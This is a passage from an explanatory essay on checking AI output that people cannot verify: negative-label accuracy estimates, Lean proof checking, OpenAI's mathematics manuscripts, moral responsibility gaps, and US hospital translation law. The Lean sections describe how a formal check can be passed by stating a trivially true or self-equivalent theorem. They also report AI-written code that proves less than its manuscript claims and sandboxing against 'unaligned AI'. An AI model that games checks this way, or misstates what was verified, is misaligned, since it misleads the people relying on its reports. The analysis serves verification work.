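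Specialists' mistakes also distort the result. If they wrongly rule out their own field in 10% of the cases where it is the answer, regardless of what the AI chose, the estimate for the same AI falls from 85% to about 77%. Yin and colleagues say existing methods for handling biased and mistaken labels might correct such problems, but they do not include those methods.

A "no" also carries less information than a full answer. To get the same precision as n full answers, the researchers need

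n × (1 + (K − 2) / A)

negative ones. With four options and 85% accuracy, it takes about 1,000 negative answers to replace 300 full ones. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 71 for each.

No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues used questions with known answers and generated the ruled-out options from those answers. The experiments therefore test the mathematics, not the reliability of real experts. The table gives estimates for GPT-5-nano, except in mathematics, where the model is GPT-4.1-nano. All are averaged over three runs. The last column combines the ruled-out options with a small set of known answers, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

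| Questions | Accuracy using all known answers | Ruled-out options only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| US medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| Mathematics with written reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The estimate from the ruled-out options alone was within about two to four points of the first column. The combined estimate was within a point everywhere except science, where the set of questions is small and the AI happened to do unusually well on the sample of known answers.

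The method did badly when an AI had to sort about 500 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The AI's accuracy was 19% when measured against known answers, but the estimate from ruled-out options was 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. With this many options and an AI this inaccurate, Yin and colleagues would have needed many more labels.

They also used the estimates to search automatically for better AI systems, scoring each candidate by its estimated accuracy. The systems found this way beat hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions. Negative answers can therefore help developers improve a system as well as measure it.

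For a single patient, the method gives much less protection. With four possible diagnoses, one randomly chosen specialist would expose a wrong diagnosis only half the time, when their field covers either the AI's diagnosis or the correct one. The hospital could instead ask all four specialists. If one says yes and the others say no, and each is reliable about their own field, the group has verified the diagnosis even though no member could have done so alone. Hardwig thought that in such cases the group itself might have the knowledge.

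This works only if the right answer is on the list. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks may not reduce to a list. Translation is one such task, because there is no short set of candidate sentences with an expert for each. A partial version might still help the doctor. A Chinese-speaking pharmacist who knew no English could rule out "seizure of seizure" as a diagnosis, but would have no reason to question a fluent sentence with a plausible but wrong dose.

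### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a check can cover every step of a proof, even when no person has followed it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps, and the most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean.

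A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that the proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and previously proved theorems, and rejects it if any step fails. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands the idea behind it. As long as the kernel works properly, a careless or dishonest author cannot get a false statement past it, so mathematicians don't need to trust the AI if they trust the kernel.

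Formal proofs have become too long to read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 years of combined work. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hales puts its length at 13 million lines and the time taken at 11 days.

The kernel can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a 2026 bug that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its ability to keep out false proofs. One defence is to run the proof through separate checking programs as well, which a tool called comparator can do. Comparator also builds the submitted code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops malicious code from interfering with the check. Lean's reference manual reserves comparator for high-risk situations,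 including prize competitions and "unaligned AI".

Running the check can take a lot of computing power. The Xena post describes checking Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to say anything about the proof's correctness until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code ran successfully.

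### Checking what the proof proves

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Lean's manual includes this condition even for its most basic check.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but uses natural numbers where it needs positive ones. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

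A slip that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

An author could also do this on purpose. The documentation for comparator, on Lean's package site, describes a hypothetical challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis by supplying a statement and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The organisers presumably hope for "true" or "false", but a solver could supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, with a valid proof that it is equivalent to itself. The proof would pass, and only a person reading the solution would see that it had not settled the hypothesis.

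Reading a theorem's statement is usually far easier than reading its proof. A mathematician who could never get through 13 million lines of proof can check a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, provided its terms come from a library that people have already examined. The mathematician checks that the statement expresses the intended theorem and the kernel checks the proof, so neither check requires trusting the AI.

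Some statements, however, depend on definitions that are themselves too long to check easily. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's main library. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 that belong to no general family.

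The author thinks that by far the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. This argument is reasonable for mistakes that would have made the theorem false, and therefore impossible to prove, such as leaving a group off the list. But a definition that was too broad could have let in groups that do not belong and made the theorem easier to prove.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

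OpenAI tested these safeguards on October 6, 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, as Xena notes. The kernel should catch a sign error that breaks an argument, since the next step no longer follows. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are sounder, because all three go back to a single mistake, and a manuscript picked at random had about a 55% chance of having no code. The way the kernel works is a much better reason to trust it than the withdrawals are.

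Some of the code proves less than the manuscript it accompanies. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offered formal versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. The Xena post counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its code proves only Corollary 5.4, which the Xena post calls impressive but is not the main result. A reader who knew only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily think a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

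*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), written four days after the release, reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech et al. considered normal for research at this level. The AI had produced statements faster than mathematicians were reading them, and in mid-November many of the manuscripts still needed checks, though according to the Xena post there was no reason to expect any to fail.

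The doctor with the Chinese sheet cannot use a proof checker, because nobody has formally defined when a Chinese sentence tells a patient the same thing as an English one. Small parts of the task have precise rules, such as matching the numbers and units, but a program that checked only those would still pass a sheet that gave the right doses for the wrong drugs.

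## Who is morally responsible when neither could have verified the output?

Suppose the patient with epilepsy takes the Chinese instructions home, cannot make out the third drug's name, leaves it out, and has a seizure that the drug would have prevented. It is fair to blame someone for the seizure only if they helped cause it, had enough control over their part in it, and knew, or were in a position to know, enough about what they were doing. Philosophers usually hold that control and knowledge are each necessary for responsibility and together sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Causation also matters when the blame is for an action's consequences.

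The doctor helped cause the seizure, but starting a process doesn't make someone responsible for everything that results. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automatic factory where a person presses a button and the robots, finding a part missing, build a different car from the one in the plans. Calderonio doubts that the person is fully responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control.

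Control is harder to judge. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count someone as responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. The doctor could have done so by withholding the sheet. But being responsible in this sense can be very different from being to blame, as one of their examples shows. A driver brakes for a yellow light, and a lorry close behind, too heavy to stop in time, hits the car. Only the car's driver could have made sure there was no collision, by driving on, so the definition makes that driver responsible for trying to obey the law, and not the lorry driver. A doctor is in a similar position if the only sure way to avoid mistranslations is to withhold every translation.

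The doctor could have withheld all the sheets but not just the bad ones, because the doctor didn't know which ones were bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* explains that some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control for reasons like this, though most treat the two as separate.

Ignorance excuses people only when it isn't their own fault. A doctor who skipped the hospital's training on its translation tool could be to blame for a mistake the training would have prevented, even if they had no idea of the danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a plausible argument that people who believe they are doing wrong are not excused merely because their belief falls short of knowledge. By that argument, a doctor who thought the sheet was probably unsafe could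 not use their uncertainty as an excuse.

The doctor had no such belief about the clonazepam sentence and could not have formed one by looking at the Chinese text. But the doctor knew that they could not read the text and that translation programs make mistakes. So the doctor may fail the epistemic condition for the garbled sentence and still meet it for the decision to hand over a text they could not read.

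### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would cause more and more harms for which nobody could justly take the blame. With ordinary objects, Matthias observed, responsibility follows control. Someone who burns their house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because exploding is not something a user can expect a candle to do. The argument that learning machines upset this arrangement has five premises:

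1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having a choice.
2. The programmers of a learning system do not write the rules it follows. A neural network stores what it has learned across a mass of numerical weights, which nobody can read and check for errors as they could read a list of instructions.
3. Many systems go on learning in use, so their surroundings shape their behaviour after the programmers have finished. A system that learns by trial and error will also make errors.
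4. Human experts often cannot supervise the system, because it has information they lack, because it works too fast, or because experts cost too much.
5. Society will not give these systems up, since simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions, and that blaming someone for them anyway would be unjust.

In one of the examples, which is close to the doctor's case, a program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Matthias argued that an area with an expert who could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it would not need the program. Likewise, a hospital with a Chinese interpreter on every ward would not need a translation program. The doctor's difficulty does not depend on the third premise, because a translation program that never changed after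 installation would be just as hard to check for someone who reads no Chinese.

The first premise is more doubtful, because Matthias took control to require more than knowing how often a machine goes wrong. He says in a note that a statistic about the reliability of lifts does not guarantee against errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. But people are often to blame for harms they could predict only as a risk. A drunk driver does not know whether the car will hit anyone, but is still to blame if it does. Someone who knows that one sheet in five contains a dangerous mistake, and hands the sheets out when a safer option is available, knows enough to deserve blame.

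Harm that is nobody's fault is nothing new when the risk was small and worth taking. Matthias described a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and the long delay in radio signals. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Since this can happen with a vehicle that doesn't learn, learning machines may make such cases more common without creating a new kind. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also challenges the view that the gap is a serious problem. *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the difficulty to how we think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology.

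*Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* examines whether someone could close a responsibility gap just by declaring that they take responsibility. A doctor who did this could come to owe the family an explanation, an apology or help. But saying "I take responsibility" after the seizure cannot make it true that the doctor knew about the error beforehand, so it would not close a gap in blame.

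### Could it be nobody's fault?

Suppose everyone did all that could reasonably be asked of them. The hospital had tested the program on thousands of sentences and found dangerous errors to be rare. No interpreter could come before the patient had to leave. The doctor compared the numerals, told the patient that a machine had translated the text, and gave a number to call. If the patient still has a seizure, blaming one of these people would punish them for bad luck. The patient can receive care and money anyway, because a society can spread the cost of accidents through taxes and insurance without finding a culprit.

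This defence is easy to manufacture. A hospital that never tests its translations will have no evidence that they are dangerous, so its managers can truthfully say that nobody knew, even though bilingual reviewers could have told them. The claim that nobody is responsible is therefore believable only for the harm that remains after people have taken reasonable steps to find out about the danger, and only with evidence that they did.

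### The decision to rely on the program

A more demanding answer is that the doctor is responsible for deciding to rely on the translation, but not for knowing what it said. This fits what the doctor could control and know, and it explains why we might judge two doctors alike if they took the same careless risk but only one patient was harmed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that even foreseen consequences add nothing to the blame a person incurs by deciding to do wrong.

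Whether the decision was wrong depends on the alternatives. For an instruction of one sentence, let p be the chance that the translation contains a dangerous error, L the harm such an error would do, and W the harm of sending the patient home with English only. Handing over the translation does less harm on average when

p × L < W, or p < W / L

If a dangerous error would do 20 times as much harm as leaving the patient with the English original, the doctor should hand over the translation only when the chance of such an error is below 5%. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but a doctor can judge them roughly. To estimate the chance of an error, the doctor has to rely on tests somebody else has run.

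This account is little help in judging a doctor who decided well. If relying on the program was reasonable, the doctor is not to blame, and the family's question about the seizure has no answer unless someone else is responsible. The account can also overstate how much the doctor decided. A doctor with 30 patients waiting, no interpreter and a button marked "approve" chose to approve, but other people had already removed the better options.

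### The organisation that arranged the work

Those other people worked for the hospital, or for the company that built the program. The hospital chose the software, decided how many interpreters to employ, and could have paid bilingual reviewers to check a sample. It also handles far more translations than any doctor. If it sends out 5,000 sheets a year and 2% contain a dangerous error, it can expect about 100 such sheets a year. So the kind of statistic that Matthias dismissed gives the hospital good reason to act, even though a doctor can't use it to tell which sheets are bad.

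Blaming the organisation can also make sense when each person inside it has an excuse. Jiang and Naumov describe US states where a death-row prisoner can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible on Jiang and Naumov's definition, because neither could have prevented the execution alone. Suppose a hospital hires interpreters only when its medical and finance directors both agree, and both refuse. Each director has the excuse that the other's refusal was enough to block the plan, but the hospital does not, because its directors together could have approved it.

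Matthias has also moved towards holding organisations to account. According to The Irish Times (2023), he proposed to remedy the gap by tackling companies like Google and Apple.

But saying that "the hospital" is responsible may leave the family with no person who can explain or apologise. Hundreds of people may have made small decisions that led to the sheet, and an organisation can use their number to hide the few who knew of the danger and could have stopped it. The hospital's power and ability to pay compensation also don't make it guilty. If it tested the program properly and compared it with the human translators available to it, its decision may have been as reasonable as the doctor's.

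### The doctor and the program as a group

Perhaps the doctor and the program are responsible for the mistake as a group, since neither would have produced the sheet alone. If a group can know something that none of its members knows, as Hardwig thought possible, perhaps it can also be responsible for something that none of them is responsible for.

Groups can reach decisions that most of their members reject. Suppose a committee of three will adopt a translation program only if it is accurate enough and staff can catch its remaining errors.

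| | Accurate enough? | Can staff catch the errors? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two questions and follows the results, it adopts a program that two of its three members think it should reject. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It suggests that a group's way of deciding can give it a view of its own, which is some reason to hold the group responsible as well as its members.

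A doctor and a program could also follow such a rule. For instance, the doctor could send out a sheet if the program gives the translation a high score and the doctor sees nothing wrong in the backtranslation. But the committee's members can explain their votes, notice that their procedure produced an odd result, and change it. The program cannot do any of this in the sense that responsibility requires. If the doctor asked it why it wrote "Clonazepam-am-bridge", the answer would at best be another output that the doctor could not verify.

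A group can sometimes be answerable even when one member cannot answer for their part. A company can answer for the work of an employee who has died, because colleagues can read the files, explain what happened, compensate the customer and change the rules. This depends on whether the remaining members can account for what the missing one did. Hardwig's physicists could together answer for every part of their paper, but the doctor cannot account for the Chinese sentence. The developer's engineers might be able to reproduce the error, the hospital could have a bilingual colleague examine it, and either could change how the program works or how staff use it. A group that includes them is an ordinary group of people who use a machine, and it has a much better claim to be answerable than the doctor and the program do.

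### Three versions of the same mistake

Each answer is more or less plausible depending on what happened before the doctor handed over the sheet. In one version, the doctor translates the instruction and prints it without checking it. In another, the doctor reads a backtranslation that looks right because translating the text back has hidden the error. In the third, the doctor uses a check that the hospital's own tests have shown to miss such errors.

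| Who is responsible? | No check | Backtranslation looked right | Check known to miss such errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Hard to believe, unless waiting was dangerous | Plausible, if the hospital had tested the check | Hard to believe, because somebody knew |
| The doctor, for relying on the program | Yes, if there was time for a check | Probably not | Yes, if the doctor knew and had a better option |
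| The hospital | Yes, if it provided no check and no interpreter | Yes, if it had never tested the check | Yes, especially if it did not warn the doctor |
| The doctor and the program as a group | They barely worked as a group | The best case for a group, but only the doctor can answer | Only people could have replaced the check |

In the earlier hypothetical hospital, 10% of translated sentences were wrong. If all those errors are dangerous and the limit is 5%, it is a mistake for the doctor to hand over an unchecked sentence. The doctor could reasonably rely on the better of the two checks, which left about 3% of the accepted sentences wrong, but not on the weaker one, which left about 9% wrong.

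A doctor who has never heard about the weak check's record will think the risk is only 3%. They have taken the same steps as a careful colleague, and whoever withheld the test results from them is much more to blame. If the hospital warned the doctor, the doctor is responsible too, unless every other option was worse. In an emergency even a 9% risk may be worth taking, but the doctor should tell the patient about it, since the patient will bear it.

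### Does a theorem show that a gap is unavoidable?

These verdicts assume that people can share out responsibility sensibly if they know the facts. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that for some combinations of people and AI systems no such division is possible. They require a division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

- Attributability: nobody has a share unless their action affected the outcome.
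- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies when people and AI systems influence each other in a loop. It assumes that the loop settles into a single stable pattern, and that each AI's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would have it do and a policy of its own. It also assumes that everyone who affects an outcome, and nobody else, can foresee it to some degree.

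Tibebu and Shemtaga then measure how independent each AI is. They multiply the share of its actions that fall outside what a human would approve by the share of its beliefs that a human supervisor could not work out from their own. Call the lowest such figure in the loop λ. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − λ. If the loop has n members, their shares can add up to at most

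n × (1 − λ)

which is less than 1 whenever λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. For one person and one AI, the threshold is 0.5. If λ is 0.7, each can have a share of at most 0.3, and 40% of the responsibility has nowhere to go.

The doctor's case fits these assumptions badly. The doctor writes the English, the program translates it, and the doctor decides whether to use the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt arrangements in which people review an AI's output and the AI does not adapt to their response. The process becomes more like a loop if the doctor keeps rewording the English until the backtranslation looks right. Even then, λ depends on which outputs the human would approve, and a doctor who reads no Chinese has no opinion about which Chinese sentence is better.

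The theorem also covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, which rules out the hospital and the developer by definition. But both affected the patient's seizure. Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a proof that every loop produces such outcomes, arguing that an outsider's action does not change the rules by which those inside respond. But an outsider can change what they respond to. A pharmacist who warns the doctor about the word "bridge" may prevent the seizure without changing how the program or the doctor works.

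The foreseeability condition has a problem even when no AI is involved. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins it, fires at a sleeping stranger and kills them. The chance of killing the stranger was one in six, so the condition limits the shooter's share of the responsibility to at most one sixth. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, but there is nobody else to take the rest. Most people would say that the shooter is fully responsible for taking the risk. The condition makes the same mistake when it limits a careless doctor's share to 3% because the chance of harm was 3%. It is stronger than the ordinary idea that people should answer only for what they could foresee.

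Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and they say the test confirms only that the model is internally consistent. Their hospital example, which uses invented figures for five doctors and three AI systems, falls far below the threshold (0.175, compared with 0.667).

They suggest that people could assign responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals, perhaps using Shapley values, which give each member the average difference that adding them makes. The seizure required both a bad translation and a decision to hand it over, so the doctor and the program would each get half the responsibility. This is a reasonable way to divide causal responsibility, but using it to divide blame would assign half to software, which cannot bear any.

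### Why the nearest person may take the blame

In practice, the doctor may end up with the half of the responsibility that software cannot bear. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, but this protects the technology's reputation.

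One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water, because they thought there was too much water. The control room gave them no direct reading of the level in the tank. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters. A *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later was "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

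Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Elish says the pilots had enough information to react, but she objects that people judged their mistakes apart from the system that had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then gave them control in an emergency.

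The operators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, largely escaped blame. The machine's display showed that no dose had been delivered when one had, so the operators could not have known they were overdosing patients. By the time the press reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer's software.

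A doctor who hands over a Chinese sheet without a check is like the Therac-25 operators, because nothing in front of the doctor shows that anything is wrong. A backtranslation could make the doctor's position worse. If it hides the error, the doctor is no more able to prevent the harm, but the record will show that they had a check and approved the sheet, which makes it look as though they missed something.

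### How people assign blame in experiments

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. They analysed the responses of 274 people who watched videos from a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it judged unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

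Afterwards, participants rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those with only one action to choose from felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly with the number of options. The results for the AI's responsibility are unclear, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

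People with a single option had also probably crashed the drone less often, because that option was always the right one until the last round and they made better decisions. Some of the responsibility felt by people with more options may have been for earlier crashes that they could have avoided. Still, the finding is relevant to a doctor whose screen offers only "approve" and "reject". Participants rejected everything in under 2% of decisions, probably because doing so would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues warn designers against adding such pseudo-choices to make oversight look meaningful.

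The second set of experiments comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, 1,801 people read a story about two teammates who process bank loans. The first teammate was always human, while the second was a human for half of the participants and an AI for the rest. In the story, an internal investigation finds that the team made a mistake, but participants aren't told which teammate made it. They moved a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the first teammate.

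| Participant's role | Mistake | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Observer | Falsified financial information | about 65 | 51.4 |
| Observer | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Teammate | Loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Observer | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Teammate | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

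In every comparison, people assigned the human more responsibility when the human was paired with an AI, by between 7 and about 14 points, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues had not preregistered the studies, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance. They attribute it to people seeing an AI as having less freedom to act. In the study that tested this explanation, perceived freedom statistically accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point difference. However, participants rated freedom after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to justify the blame they had already given.

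Participants also could not use the slider to assign any responsibility to the bank that put the two teammates together or the company that built the AI. The results therefore show how people assign blame when they can divide it only between a person and a machine. A family that also knew about the hospital's decisions might judge differently.

The two experiments are compatible because one varied how much choice the human had and the other varied who the human's partner was. A doctor could feel little responsibility for a sheet they had no real choice about and still get most of the blame from the patient's family.

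Neither experiment can show who deserves blame. The bank stories contained no evidence about which teammate made the mistake, so participants who rated the human at 65 relied on an assumption about people and machines. In the drone experiment, participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer, although most philosophical accounts deny that a computer can be a moral agent.

On the view that Matthias takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, a person is responsible if others can rightly resent, thank or praise them. The fact that people resent someone is therefore not enough to show that the person is responsible, because the resentment may be mistaken. The people who blamed the operators at Three Mile Island, for example, could have been wrong about what the operators were able to see, and learning about the missing gauge would have given those people a reason to change their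 minds.

The doctor's equivalent of the missing gauge is a record of what was possible that evening, including whether an interpreter was available, what the backtranslation looked like, and whether the hospital had told its doctors which errors a backtranslation can hide.

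## What do laws and professional rules require of someone who cannot check the output?

A US hospital that gives patients machine-translated discharge instructions without having a translator review them is probably breaking a federal rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination by national origin in health care, which can include a patient's language. A regulation under that law binds nearly every hospital, clinic and insurer in the country. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a page of the US government's online code of regulations, gives its text. If a hospital uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

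- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The clonazepam instruction arguably meets all three conditions, since the patient needs it to follow the treatment, a mistake could be life-threatening, and "bridge" is figurative. The lawyer Nguyen (2026) points out in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* that many health documents will meet at least one. Directions to the car park might meet none. California Health Care Foundation's *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (2026) describes more freedom to use AI for such administrative text.

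A bilingual nurse does not automatically count as a qualified translator under the regulation issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The HHS letter *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) explains that translators must have shown that they can write and understand both languages, and that saying they are fluent is not enough. They must also know the specialised vocabulary and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality.

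The regulation therefore requires review by someone with the knowledge the doctor lacks, but it sets no limit on the errors that may remain after the review. In the Seattle comparison, professional translators made serious errors in a fifth of the Chinese passages. The duty to review also doesn't depend on how good the software is, so it applies even in Spanish, where the machine and the professionals did equally well. A hospital that sent the translator only the sentences a doctor had rejected could not safely assume it had complied, because nobody qualified would have read the rest.

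### Emergencies and rare languages

The regulation lets an unqualified adult, or even a child, interpret temporarily during an emergency, but it has no such exception for machine translation. HHS wrote in its letter that if an ambulance worker has to treat someone urgently and no other language help is available, using machine translation while looking for an interpreter may be reasonable. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. The letter is nonbinding advice on how HHS reads the regulation.

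A doctor with thirty patients waiting is not clearly facing an emergency of this kind, and the patient might be able to wait for a telephone interpreter. A later check protects the patient only if the hospital can still reach them. Professional translation commonly takes several days, so a patient told to take clonazepam for one week could be most of the way through the course before anyone noticed the mistake.

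Patients may not know to be careful. When HHS wrote the regulation, it decided against requiring hospitals to tell patients about machine translation, according to Nguyen. In a later letter, HHS recommended a warning when the text is minor enough to need no review. An unreviewed emergency translation carries more risk, so a warning would make at least as much sense there.

A hospital may be unable to find a translator for a rare language, and the regulation makes no exception for this either. For conversations, the definition of a qualified interpreter allows hospitals to use two interpreters, one working between the patient's language and a third language, such as Spanish, and the other between that language and English. But a qualified translator must know both English and the patient's language. The best available option may be for interpreters to go through the English sheet aloud, which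 leaves the patient with nothing to reread at home.

A hospital that couldn't find a translator would have some defence, because its general duty is to take "reasonable steps". HHS judges compliance partly by how important the communication is and partly by how well the hospital's procedures work. A hospital that had already commissioned translations of its most common instructions would be in a stronger position than one that started looking for a translator only when a patient needed one.

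### Who enforces the review

The HHS Office for Civil Rights can investigate a hospital that breaks these language access rules, and patients can sometimes sue, according to *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025). Youdelman and de Kervor add that the 2025 presidential order making English the official language does not change hospitals' duties.

The duty to review machine translations remains in force after two later legal changes. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the same regulations, but those parts concerned gender identity, and in June 2026 HHS confirmed that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination. Then, on July 23, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an older ban on discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Disparate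 impact means that a policy harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change affects only Title VI, so it leaves the translation rule in place.

The change may still weaken enforcement. Earlier in the year, the health-law professor Rosenbaum (2026) argued in *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* that the disparate-impact test had supported the use of translators and interpreters. A hospital that skips reviews to save money usually doesn't intend to harm its Chinese patients, so a rule against intentional discrimination would be hard to use against it. Enforcement would then depend more on the specific duty.

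Enforcement also relies heavily on complaints, and a patient who reads only Chinese may not know that the sheet differs from what the doctor wrote.

Some states rely on disclosure instead. California requires a disclaimer on certain AI communications that no human has reviewed, and Texas requires health providers to disclose their use of AI. A disclaimer might lead the patient to ask a bilingual relative for help, but it doesn't show which line is wrong. In May 2026 the California Senate was considering a stricter bill, AB 1242, under which AI output without human review would not count as a translation by a qualified translator.

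### Software that lets the doctor check its advice

US law treats software that advises doctors differently depending on whether they can examine the reasons for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these include software. Since 2016 section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted clinical decision software that meets four criteria:

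1. It does not process medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

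Software that fails any of these criteria is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. A program that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, so it is a device even if it explains its results well.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding. It is dated January 29 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. Innolitics, a consultancy, transcribes the full text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

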